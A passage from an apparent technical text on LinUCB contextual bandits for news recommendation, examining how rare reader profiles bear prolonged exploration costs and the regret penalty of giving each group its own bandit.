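$$2\beta\sqrt{x^\top V^{-1}x} \ge \Delta,$$

where $\beta$ is the multiplier of the exploration bonus. Each showing to similar readers makes the left-hand side smaller. With $\beta = 2.358$, the value used for LinUCB earlier, and a gap of 0.1, a group that shares no features with other readers may have to see the worse article about 2,200 times before the guarantee rules it out. A common profile gets there eventually. A profile that appears 650 times in a million visits may not get there before the article has left the pool.

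The site could give each group its own bandit, with its own tolerated budget, so that the guarantee applies to the group's own losses. But the bandits would no longer learn from each other's readers. With $G$ equal groups, the exploration term grows from $d\sqrt T$ to $d\sqrt{GT}$. With five groups, the term is 2.2 times as large. With groups as small as the middling profile, it is about 39 times as large, and each bandit would have only 650 visits to learn about 20 articles.
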